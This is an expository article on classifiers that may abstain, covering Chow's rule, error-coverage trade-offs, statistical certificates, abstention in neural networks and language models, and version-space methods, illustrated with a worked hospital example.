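# Reliable learning with abstention: classifiers that refuse inputs outside a reference class, and what the guarantee costs to compute

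## Predictions, refusals and reference classes

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories: an email into spam or not spam, a tumour into benign or malignant. Ordinarily the rule has to answer every time. In reliable learning with abstention, the classifier may abstain, or return no prediction, on some cases, and in exchange its designers ask for a stronger guarantee about the cases it does answer. Refused cases go elsewhere, perhaps to a doctor or to a slower and more expensive model. The guarantee can require more unanswered cases, more training examples or more computing time, and a method that needs little of one can need an impractical amount of another.

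In 1957 and again in 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can abstain, for problems whose statistics are fully known in advance. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the harder problem of learning from only a finite sample of past cases. They had in mind fields such as medical diagnosis, where leaving some cases unanswered may be acceptable and a rule that must always answer may be unable to achieve a very low error rate.

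### One rule and 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a treatment will work for a patient. The input, $x$, is a list of $d$ numbers the hospital knows about the patient, such as age, weight and blood pressure. The label, $y$, is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not. The data distribution, $D$, gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Nobody knows $D$, but past and future patients are all independent draws from it.

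A classifier $c$ assigns 0 or 1 to each input. A false positive is a prediction of 1 when the label is 0, in which case the hospital gives a useless treatment. A false negative is a prediction of 0 when the label is 1, in which case the hospital withholds a treatment that would have helped.

The selector is a separate rule that determines which inputs to accept for prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener allow it to be random, so that it accepts an input $x$ with probability $g(x)$. In its simplest form the selector is deterministic and defines a region $S$ of accepted inputs.

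Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients. The selector accepts 600 of them, and the classifier errs on 24 of those. It would have erred on 120 of the 400 refused patients. If we treat these 1,000 patients as the whole population, so that proportions are probabilities, four numbers describe the rule.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | probability that a random input is accepted | 600/1,000 = 60% |
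| Conditional error | probability of a wrong prediction, given acceptance | 24/600 = 4% |
| Joint error | probability of acceptance together with a wrong prediction | 24/1,000 = 2.4% |
| Error without refusal | probability of a wrong prediction if the classifier always answers | 144/1,000 = 14.4% |

Joint error equals coverage times conditional error (0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024). The two errors are easy to confuse, but joint error can't be interpreted without knowing the coverage. If the hospital randomly keeps only 60 of the 600 accepted patients, 2.4 errors remain on average, and joint error drops from 2.4% to 0.24%. Conditional error is still 4%, so a patient who receives a prediction is no safer than before. The two errors move together only when coverage is fixed, in which case a learner that minimizes one also minimizes the other.

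### Halfspaces

Selectors and classifiers can have any shape in principle, but much of the theory concerns a simple one, the halfspace. Suppose each patient is a dot on a sheet of paper, with age running across and blood pressure running up. A halfspace is everything on one side of a straight line across the sheet, including the empty paper between the dots. With three measurements per patient, the dividing line becomes a plane, and with $d$ measurements it is called a hyperplane.

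A halfspace is the set of inputs $x$ with $\langle x, w\rangle \ge t$, where $\langle x, w\rangle$ is the sum of the measurements in $x$, weighted by $w$, and $t$ is a threshold. A clinician would recognize this as a points score with a cut-off. The halfspace is homogeneous if $t = 0$, in which case its bounding hyperplane passes through the origin. A halfspace can be used as a classifier, which predicts 1 on one side and 0 on the other, or as a selector, which accepts inputs on one side and refuses those on the other.

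### What a learning guarantee promises

A learner receives labelled examples drawn from $D$ and outputs a classifier, a selector, or both. How good the output can be depends first on our assumptions about the labels.

A problem is realizable if some classifier in the class makes no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume realizability, with every label determined by an unknown classifier from a known class. Abstention permits a weaker assumption, that some classifier makes no errors on a sizeable region of inputs. Even this is a strong assumption for medical data, where patients with the same record often have different outcomes.

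The agnostic setting assumes nothing about how labels arise. Zero error may be impossible, so the learner's error is compared with that of the best member of the class, which is called opt. The type of error measured depends on the problem. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification with Halfspaces* (Huang and Juba, 2025) defines opt as the smallest conditional error that any permitted pair of classifier and selector achieves. If the best pair available to the hospital errs on 4% of the patients it accepts, opt is 4%, and no learner restricted to those pairs can do better.

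Guarantees then say how close to opt the learner gets. An additive guarantee promises error at most opt plus a small amount. A multiplicative guarantee promises error at most some factor times opt. Compare "opt plus 2 points" with "three times opt":

| opt | opt plus 2 points | three times opt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 22% | 60% |

The multiplicative guarantee is far more useful for a nearly perfect rule but worthless for a mediocre one. Some guarantees lie in between, with a factor that grows as opt shrinks. For example, if the guaranteed error is about the square root of opt, an opt of 1% gives an error of roughly 10%. All these guarantees allow a small probability of failure, usually written $\delta$, because the training sample may be unrepresentative.

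A guarantee is of little use if the promised rule takes centuries to find. Theorists call an algorithm efficient when it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (the number of measurements, the number of examples, the precision asked for). With $d = 50$ yes-or-no measurements, a method that takes $d^3$ steps needs 125,000 steps. A method that tries every subset of the measurements needs about $10^{15}$, and each further measurement doubles the work. Even when data from a few thousand patients contain enough information to identify a good rule, there may be no known algorithm that can find it in reasonable time.

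Guarantees also differ in which input distributions they cover. The strongest kind holds for every distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe it as a game in which an adversary picks the distribution after seeing the learner's algorithm. Many problems are intractable under this requirement, so theorists also study Gaussian inputs, where each measurement independently follows the standard bell curve but the labels remain arbitrary. In two dimensions, the patients form a round cloud that is densest at the centre, and any line through the centre splits it exactly in half. A homogeneous halfspace, whose boundary passes through the centre, therefore always has coverage 50%. Huang and Juba use this to replace conditional error with joint error, which is easier to handle.

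Hospital records don't follow a spherical Gaussian distribution. Sex is recorded as a binary value, and many laboratory values are badly skewed. A guarantee for an algorithm on Gaussian inputs therefore doesn't cover these records without a separate proof. But restricting inputs to this distribution makes impossibility results stronger, because it shows that the problem's difficulty doesn't depend on contrived inputs.

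### The reference class problem

Conditional error describes a group, but a patient wants to know how far to trust the prediction about her. In the example, the classifier is wrong for 14.4% of all patients, 4% of accepted patients and 30% of refused ones. This patient was accepted, so the 4% rate seems to apply to her. But she also belongs to other groups, namely patients over seventy, diabetics, and accepted diabetics over seventy, and the classifier's error rate may be different in each. The treatment's success rate raises the same difficulty because it also varies from group to group.

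Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A reference class is a set of cases that includes the one being predicted and whose record is supposed to justify the prediction. John Venn discussed the problem in 1866. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it extends well beyond the view that probabilities are frequencies, against which critics had usually raised it.

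In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) say that the reference class problem arises exactly when an individual belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the property of interest has a different frequency in each. Their example is an insurer that wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every respect, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her in some way, and there are many ways to choose them.

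Very small reference classes are unreliable because they contain too little data. Suppose the hospital finds four past patients who closely match its new patient, and the treatment worked for all four. If the true success rate for such patients were only one half, four successes out of four would still happen one time in sixteen. The problem is worse if the hospital searches many groups for a good record. Among a hundred separate groups of four with that same rate, about six would have a perfect record by luck, and the search would select those groups.

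A very large reference class can give a misleading error rate despite having plenty of data. The 14.4% figure uses all 1,000 patients, but it averages the accepted group, with 4% error, and the refused group, with 30% error. It is more than three times the risk for an accepted patient and about half the risk for a refused one. Adding patients in the same proportions would make the 14.4% estimate more precise, but no closer to either group's error rate.

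Hans Reichenbach's classic advice, from 1949, was to use the narrowest class for which one has a reliable frequency. That works well when the candidate classes are nested. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives an example where they are not. Suppose 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve. Flint, a dachshund, belongs to both classes, but neither is narrower than the other, and there are no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach's instruction for such cases was to form no judgment, which amounts to abstention. Thorn finds this too strict and thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability of Flint living to twelve lies between 0.4 and 0.6. That conclusion is sensible but not guaranteed, because the rate among dogs that belong to both classes could lie outside that range.

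Doctors face the same choice, and philosophers of medicine still disagree about it. Jonathan Fuller proposed interpreting the probabilities in evidence-based medicine as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023) replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misidentifies the difficulty, because someone must still decide which objective considerations the judgment should be based on.

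Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in bulk. Two statistical models may fit the known records equally well but disagree about a large share of patients. We can then check the outcomes of the patients for whom one model gives a clearly higher probability than the other. The models' average predictions for this group differ, so at least one model must be wrong about it, and its owner can use the outcomes to correct it. Large disagreements can be removed this way, but Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single patient, whose outcome is not enough evidence to correct a model.

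A selector partly answers the question of which reference class to use, because it treats the region it accepts as the reference class and makes no predictions outside it. *Personalized Prediction by Learning Halfspace Reference Classes under Well-Behaved Distribution* (Huang and Juba, 2025) goes further with an algorithm that searches for a suitable region around the query point, the input that needs a prediction.

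### Why coverage needs a floor

A learner that only has to avoid errors on the inputs it accepts can reject every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that this trivially achieves zero risk. A learner that accepts only a tight region around one past patient, and predicts the outcome already in his file, also makes no errors but is hardly better.

Reichenbach's rule has the same problem. The narrowest class containing Flint contains only Flint, so the frequency of long-lived dogs in it is either zero or one. Thorn explains that if we always preferred narrower classes, this useless class would override every informative one.

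The usual remedy is to require a minimum coverage. In their work on conditional classification, Huang and Juba require the accepted region's probability to lie between two bounds, $a$ and $b$. The lower bound excludes the empty region and keeps enough patients in the accepted region for their record to be informative. The upper bound excludes selectors that accept nearly everyone, since these leave little room to improve on an ordinary classifier.

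A large reference class can still be uninformative if its members were chosen by their outcomes. In the example, the classifier is right about 856 of the 1,000 patients. An unrestricted selector could accept exactly those 856, with 85.6% coverage and no recorded errors, but this would not show whether the classifier is right about the next patient. Thorn discusses a similar case in philosophy, a class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve, which may be large but was also assembled using the outcomes. Restricting selectors to a simple family such as halfspaces prevents most of this kind of selection, because a flat boundary generally cannot pick out the successes one by one.

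The choice of coverage floor is a practical one, and a high floor can undo the benefit of refusing. If the hospital required 90% coverage, the selector would have to accept 300 of the 400 patients it now turns away. If the classifier erred on them at the same 30% rate, it would add 90 errors to the existing 24. Conditional error would rise from 4% to 12.7%, not far below the 14.4% of a rule that never refuses.

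## The trade-off between error on accepted inputs and coverage

A hospital that refuses its riskiest patients lowers its conditional error, the error rate among the patients it accepts. The coverage it gives up depends on how risk is distributed among the patients. Chow (1957) derived the optimal trade-off for machines that read printed characters. He assumed the statistics were known, assigned weights to errors, refusals and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

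### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and a refusal costs $c$. The price $c$ might stand for further tests or a specialist's time. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the treatment works for a patient with record $x$. A prediction of 1 is wrong with probability $1-\eta(x)$ and a prediction of 0 is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, so the better of the two is wrong with probability

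$$r(x) = \min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}.$$

Answering therefore has an expected loss of $r(x)$, and refusing has a loss of $c$. The hospital should answer when $r(x) < c$ and refuse when $r(x) > c$, and either choice is fine when the two are equal. One patient's decision doesn't affect another's loss, so choosing the smaller expected loss for each patient also minimizes the average over all patients, which is the joint error plus $c$ times the probability of refusal.

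The rule predicts 1 when $\eta(x) > 1-c$, predicts 0 when $\eta(x) < c$, and refuses in between. With $c = 0.2$, the hospital refuses patients whose chance of success is between 20% and 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so a learner only has to find out which side of each cut-off a patient is on.

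When there are two labels and each error carries a penalty of 1, a classifier gains nothing by refusing an input if the penalty for refusal is one half or more, because a random guess is wrong only half the time. If refusal carries no penalty, the classifier can minimize its total penalty by refusing every input.

### The error-coverage curve

Suppose the 1,000 patients fall into five bands of 200, with the classifier's chance of error at 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 40%. Chow's rule accepts the safest bands first and stops where the chance of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining. The table adds one band at a time.

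| Last band accepted | Coverage | Expected errors | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2 | 1% |
| 3% | 40% | 8 | 2% |
| 8% | 60% | 24 | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 64 | 8% |
| 40% | 100% | 144 | 14.4% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the error-coverage curve, often called the risk-coverage curve. If the hospital knows nothing about its patients beyond their bands, no selector can do better than this curve.

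If each refusal counts as 10% of an error, the hospital accepts the first three bands. Its total loss is 24 for errors plus 40 for the 400 refusals, or 64. Accepting a fourth band would raise the loss to 84, and stopping after two would raise it to 68. Any weight between 8% and 20% leads to the same selector.

The penalty for abstaining limits the risk of error for the riskiest patient accepted, which can be much higher than the average among accepted patients. With a penalty of 25%, the hospital accepts patients with a 20% chance of error, although its error rate on accepted patients is only 8%.

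Refusals have diminishing returns. Refusing the riskiest 200 patients prevents 80 errors, but the next three groups of 200 prevent 40, 16 and 6. Chow described this pattern exactly in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his result that, at each point, the slope of the curve of joint error against refusals equals the refusal threshold. The hospital can therefore compute its error rate from refusals alone, without observing outcomes, but only if its probabilities are correct. It lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies the number of newly refused patients at each step by their chance of error, and adds the results to get 80 + 40 + 16 + 6 + 2 = 144 errors.

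### Three ways to state the goal

The hospital could fix the coverage and minimize the conditional error, or fix the conditional error and maximize the coverage. It could also set a penalty for each refusal and minimize the total penalty from errors and refusals. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) uses this last formulation for learning from data.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that when the distribution is known, all three goals lead to the same kind of selector. It accepts inputs whose chance of error is below a threshold, refuses those above it, and may accept a random fraction of those exactly at the threshold. To see why, suppose a selector accepts a group of patients with 20% risk and refuses an equally large group with 8% risk. Swapping the two groups reduces errors without changing coverage. If the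 goal is to maximize coverage at a fixed error, the hospital can then accept more patients without exceeding that error.

In the example, accepting the first three bands gives the least error at 60% coverage, the most coverage at 4% error, and the lowest total loss when each refusal counts as a tenth of an error. Other targets may require randomization. For a coverage of exactly 70%, the hospital must also accept a random half of the fourth band, which gives 44 errors among 700 patients, or 6.3%. For a conditional error of exactly 5%, it can accept a random fifth of that band, which gives 32 errors among 640 patients. Minimizing the total loss never requires randomization, because accepting or refusing an input at the threshold adds the same expected loss.

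An abstention penalty is easily confused with an error target. An error target of 5% allows 64% coverage, but a penalty of 5% allows only 40% because it excludes every patient whose own risk of error is above 5%, even if the average would stay low.

The goals also lead to different results when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a new clinic sends the hospital 100 patients from each of the three safest bands and 350 from each of the other two. If the hospital still counts a refusal as a tenth of an error, coverage falls to 30% and conditional error stays at 4%. An error target of 4% gives the same result. A requirement of 60% coverage forces the hospital to accept 300 patients from the fourth band, and conditional error triples to 12%. Fixing coverage makes sense when specialists can handle only a limited number of refusals, but it lets the error rate rise when cases become harder.

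Franc and colleagues' equivalence also depends on having every possible selector available. Suppose the hospital has only three:

| Selector | Patients refused | Errors among accepted patients | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 144 | 14.4% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| C | 400 | 24 | 4% |

If coverage must be at least 80%, B is the best choice. But B never has the lowest total penalty for errors and refusals, whatever the penalty for a refusal. Moving from A to B avoids 44 errors but adds 200 refusals, which lowers the total only if the penalty for a refusal is below 22% of the penalty for an error. Moving from B to C avoids another 76 errors and adds another 200 refusals, which lowers the total whenever that percentage is below 38%. So whenever B has a lower total than A, C's is lower still. This can happen when learners restrict selectors to a simple family such as halfspaces,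 and the best selector then depends on whether the goal is to meet a coverage requirement or to minimize the total penalty.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) describe three approaches in later research. Some researchers measure error relative to coverage, others pair a classifier with a separate rejector and assign a penalty to each refusal, and a more recent group adds "refuse" to the list of labels and abstains when that label scores highest. A penalty is convenient if refusals and errors can be measured on the same scale, but in many applications they can't. For example, it is hard to say how large the penalty should be when a self-driving car hands control back to the driver.

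Learning remains difficult under all of these formulations. Cortes and colleagues note that minimizing the total cost on a training sample is computationally hard for most families of classifiers and selectors, so they minimize a smoother upper bound instead.

### Thresholding a confidence score

In practice, hospitals have to estimate $\eta(x)$, and Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed this and proposed a separate threshold for each class, which can give a better trade-off between errors and refusals.

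Much of the damage can be avoided if the classifier is fixed, because the selector then needs only a ranking. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score proper if it ranks inputs by their true chance of error. A score that rates the five bands from 1 to 5 is useless as a probability but selects the same patients as the true chances of error would. Franc and colleagues also give two ways to learn a proper score for any classifier, one of which trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss.

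This suggests a procedure that needs little computation. It takes a trained classifier and any score meant to reflect the classifier's confidence, accepts inputs whose score passes a threshold, and measures the error on accepted cases that were held out of training. Because the measured error is only an estimate, the last step is to compute an upper bound on the true error that holds with high confidence.

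The calculation is simplest when the accepted held-out cases contain no errors. Suppose there are $n$ of them and the true conditional error is $\varepsilon$. The chance of seeing no errors is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. If the true error were that high or higher, a clean record would therefore have probability at most $\delta$. We can then state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the conditional error is below

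$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so 300 accepted cases without an error give a bound of about 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% requires comparatively few extra cases, about 690 in total for a bound of 1%. Only accepted cases count, so the certificate requires more held-out data when coverage is low. The hospital needs 500 held-out patients to get 300 accepted ones at 60% coverage, and 3,000 at 10% coverage.

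The bound stays above zero no matter how long the classifier goes without an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener's selectors guarantee zero error on the inputs they accept, but only by assuming realizability.

When there are some errors, the same reasoning uses the binomial distribution. If $k$ of the $n$ accepted cases were wrong, the bound is the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability exactly $\delta$:

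$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the hospital's 600 accepted patients were held-out cases, 24 errors would give a bound of about 5.6% at 95% confidence. A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error and gives 9%. Both bounds are valid, but a hospital that needs an error below 6% could certify its selector only with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

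The bound applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If the hospital tries many thresholds and keeps the most favourable, that threshold may have passed by luck. The standard correction for $K$ thresholds is to test each at $\delta/K$. With 20 thresholds, $\delta = 0.05$ and no errors, $\ln(20/0.05)$ is about 6, so a 1% bound requires about 600 accepted cases instead of 300. The computation takes little time, since the main work is sorting the held-out cases by score.

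### Neural networks

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this procedure to deep learning. The last layer of an image classifier usually produces one positive number per class, and the numbers sum to one. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest as the confidence score. This score is often unreliable as a probability, but the method uses it only to rank the images.

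Their algorithm sorts the held-out images by score and uses binary search to find the threshold. With 5,000 images it tests 13 thresholds, so it divides $\delta$ by 13 to account for the multiple tests. They set $\delta$ to 0.001 throughout.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it always answered. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective version accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, was harder. With one guess per image, a network could meet a 2% target only by refusing about three quarters of the images. When it had five guesses and only one had to be right, the same network met the target while accepting 59% of the images.

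Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a second score, which measures how much the network's output varies when random parts of it are switched off. Either score could support a valid certificate. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10, but the simple score ranked inputs better on ImageNet. At 60% coverage with one guess, it gave 10% error there, compared with more than 20% for the second score.

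### Language models

*Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that a language model's confidence is harder to measure because its probability is spread over many possible completions rather than a short list of classes. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, and each may have a low probability even when the model nearly always gives one or the other.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, dealt with this problem by sampling, using a score called semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times, and the score is low if most of the answers have the same meaning. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small and dated by 2026 standards, on two question sets, the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA and the open-ended TriviaQA. For each model, they split the questions in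 half at random, chose a threshold on one half, and measured error and coverage on the other. They repeated this 100 times.

These are average results on CommonsenseQA for three of the models, with the Clopper-Pearson bound:

| Model | Error without refusal | Error and coverage, target 5% | Error and coverage, target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% at 66.1% | 9.2% at 86.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% at 39.1% | 9.0% at 60.8% |
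| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5% at 4.1% (14 splits only) | 7.1% at 13.2% |

The strongest of the three could answer two thirds of the questions at an error below 5%. For Vicuna-13B, 86 of the 100 splits yielded no acceptable threshold at that target, and the thresholds from the other 14 accepted almost no questions. The choice of bound also had a large effect. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% target, four of the seven models had no acceptable threshold on any split of CommonsenseQA, and six had none on any split of TriviaQA.

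Dong and Shinnou's proof doesn't cover the procedure they used in their experiments. The proof assumes $K$ thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at $\delta/K$, but in the experiments they tried every score in the calibration half as a threshold, each at the full $\delta$. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order without dividing $\delta$. That method has to stop at the first failure, whereas their algorithm continues and keeps the largest threshold that passes. Measured error stayed below the target in most cases, so this difference seems to have done little harm.

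The 5.5% error for Vicuna-13B may be partly due to this, but a correct procedure could also produce a similar error, because the theorem limits how often the search returns a bad threshold and counts a search that returns nothing as a success. If 86 out of 100 searches return nothing, 10 of the other 14 could return bad thresholds without violating a 90% guarantee.

Language models can also go wrong by answering questions that have no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats this as a separate risk and sets limits of 15% for accepting unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, at 90% confidence. Its selector accepts a question only if the scores for answerability and confidence both pass their thresholds. When the selector used answerability alone, the upper bounds on the rate of wrong answers were 56% and 61% for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, above the 50% limit.

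Small samples were a problem here too. No selector passed certification for Qwen2.5-3B. One accepted unanswerable question in 28 is a rate of 3.6%, but the upper bound was 16%, just over the limit.

An alternative to a threshold is to train the model to abstain. Such models often look better, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage to better answers rather than more accurate decisions about when to refuse. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary classifiers in 2023. The two effects are easy to confuse because a model that knows more will have a lower error at every coverage, even if it is no better at choosing what to refuse. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions measures that Gu and Hopkins proposed in 2023 to separate the quality of a confidence score from the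 accuracy of the answers.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate for a confidence threshold covers only the average error over accepted inputs. The hospital's 4% combines bands with 1%, 3% and 8% error, so a patient in the third band faces twice the stated risk. Error can be even higher for rare groups, since they contribute few errors to the total. *Learning to Reject Meets Longtail Learning* shows that when every class counts equally, however rare, the best selector has a different form from Chow's rule. A hospital that wants rare conditions to count equally therefore can't get the best selector just by refusing the least confident predictions.

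The certificate also assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. If next year's accepted patients all came from the third band, the error would be 8%, even though the original calculation was correct. Guarantees for changed input distributions need a different kind of argument. Even if the distribution stays the same, the certificate only covers errors as the evaluators defined them. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so their bounds apply to that measure and only indirectly to whether the answers are actually correct.

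Finally, a valid certificate doesn't show how well the selector compares with the alternatives. Suppose the hospital's score identifies the safest band correctly but ranks the other 800 patients at random. Those 800 have an average error of 17.75%, so the hospital can accept only about 44 of them at a conditional error of 4%. Its coverage is 24%, while a perfect ranking would allow 60%. With enough held-out data, both selectors would receive the same certificate.

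A better threshold can't fix a poor ranking, and sometimes no threshold on the classifier's own confidence gives the right region. Cortes and colleagues give an example in which the classifier predicts 1 when a single measurement is above a cut-off and 0 when it is below. Confidence is the distance from the cut-off, so a confidence threshold always refuses a band centred on the cut-off. The unreliable cases are all those below a certain value, however far below. The best selector refuses all of them, which no such band can do.

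A classifier trained to do well on all inputs might not be the best one for the accepted region either. Geifman and El-Yaniv called training the classifier and selector together the most challenging open question. Huang and Juba note that earlier agnostic methods, including those based on confidence scores, don't combine efficient computation with a guarantee relative to the best classifier and selector.

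## Answering only where every consistent classifier agrees

A learner can guarantee zero errors on the inputs it accepts if its class of classifiers contains a perfect one. It keeps every classifier that fits all the training examples, a set called the version space, and answers only when they all make the same prediction. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this strategy the consistent selective strategy. The perfect classifier fits the training examples, so it is in the version space, and any unanimous prediction must therefore be correct.

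The argument involves no probability, so an unlucky sample can't cause an error. It only leaves more classifiers in the version space, which lowers coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no strategy with the same guarantee can accept more inputs. If two consistent classifiers disagree on a patient, either could be the true one, so a learner that must never err has to refuse to classify that patient.

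### One cut-off and 99 patients

For example, a hospital might use one laboratory value, scaled so that patients are spread evenly from 0 to 100, to predict whether a treatment will work. The treatment works for everyone above some unknown cut-off and for nobody below it. Among 99 past patients, the highest value with a failure is 41.2 and the lowest with a success is 43.1, so every cut-off between the two fits the records. All of these cut-offs predict failure for a new patient at 30 and success for one at 60, so the hospital gives those predictions. They disagree about a patient at 42, so it refuses to predict. It refuses only patients between 41.2 and 43.1, which makes its coverage 98.1%.

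The gap around the cut-off is typically about 2 units long. The 99 patients divide the scale into 100 intervals with an average length of 1 unit, but the cut-off is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. The nearest patient on each side is about 1 unit away on average, so the hospital refuses about 2% of patients. Doubling the number of examples halves that share.

If the hospital had to answer every time, it could place its cut-off in the middle of the gap and err on about 0.5% of patients. By abstaining, it refuses about four patients for each error it avoids. El-Yaniv and Wiener also consider accepting a random fraction of the disputed inputs. Accepting half of them would give the hospital 99% coverage and a joint error of about 0.25%.

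### When the premises fail

The guarantee requires correct labels and a class that contains the true classifier. Suppose the true cut-off is 42, but a clerk wrongly records a failure for the patient at 43.1, and the lowest recorded success is at 44. Only cut-offs between 43.1 and 44 fit these records. All of them predict failure for a new patient at 42.5, whom the treatment would have helped, and nothing in the records reveals the mistake.

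The same wrong label on a patient at 70 would be easier to notice. No cut-off puts 70 on the failing side and the patients in their sixties on the other, so the version space is empty and the method stops. Such contradictions are less common with more measurements per patient, because halfspaces can then fit more wrong labels.

The class can also be too small. Suppose the treatment is toxic above 99.5 and fails there. With 61% probability, none of the 99 past patients falls in that range, and every consistent cut-off then predicts success for patients whom the treatment would harm. A class of rules with both a lower and an upper cut-off would prevent this, but the hospital would then have to refuse everyone above its highest recorded success, about another 1% of patients.

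### Checking agreement for halfspaces

With $d$ measurements there are usually infinitely many consistent halfspaces, so a learner can't compare them one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner instead tests each new patient. It adds her to the training examples with label 1 and checks whether any halfspace fits them all, then does the same with label 0. If both checks succeed, two consistent halfspaces disagree about her and the learner refuses. If only one succeeds, the learner predicts that label.

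Each check looks for weights $w$ and a threshold $t$ that satisfy

$$\langle x_i, w\rangle \ge t \ \text{ if } y_i = 1, \qquad \langle x_i, w\rangle \le t-1 \ \text{ if } y_i = 0.$$

The 1 in the second inequality only sets the scale of the weights. The inequalities form a linear feasibility problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. With 1,000 past patients and 50 measurements, the problem has 1,001 inequalities and 51 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Describing the whole accepted region in advance could be much harder, since El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on the number of its flat faces grows exponentially with $d$.

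The test doesn't use the new patient's outcome, so a hospital can run it on a batch of patients with unknown outcomes and measure its coverage before making any predictions.

The accepted region also differs from the one a confidence threshold gives. A halfspace that contains two points contains the whole segment between them, so a new patient surrounded by past successes always gets a 1, however close she is to the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved the usual distance-based selector for linear classifiers by making it accept every patient on whom all consistent classifiers agree.

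### Reliable and probably useful learning

Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988) defined this kind of guarantee two decades earlier. Their learner produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if every "yes" and "no" is correct. It is useful if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Later researchers call this reliable and probably useful learning.

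Rivest and Sloan wanted to learn complicated rules from a teacher who breaks them into simple steps. Their example is a simplified tax definition of a dependent, with seven steps such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". Each step joins two earlier items with "and" or "or", and the teacher gives labelled examples for one step at a time. At the last step, the learner can choose from seven facts about the person and six earlier results, which allows roughly 650 combinations, counting negations. The learner can therefore check them all and keep every one that fits the examples.

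Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps every consistent candidate for each step because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If it kept only one good guess per step, an occasional wrong value would corrupt the examples for the next step. Instead, it discards any example on which the candidates for an earlier step disagree, so it learns each step from correct values only. The finished program refuses to answer when the candidates for any step disagree, and it can identify that step so the teacher knows where more examples would help.

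### The number of examples

Agreement among all consistent classifiers takes more data than finding one good classifier. For a finite class of $N$ classifiers and $m$ examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner refuses at most a share

$$\frac{N\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

of inputs. The standard bound on the error of a consistent classifier that always answers has $\ln N$ in place of $N\ln 2$. With 1,000 candidate rules and 95% confidence, about 100 examples bring the error bound down to 10%, but it takes about 7,000 to do the same for refusals.

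For some classes this difference is unavoidable. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, each rule predicts success for exactly one type of patient. A failure in one type eliminates only that type's rule, so the remaining rules disagree about the types not yet seen until the learner sees a success. A learner that predicted failure for everyone would be wrong about only one type.

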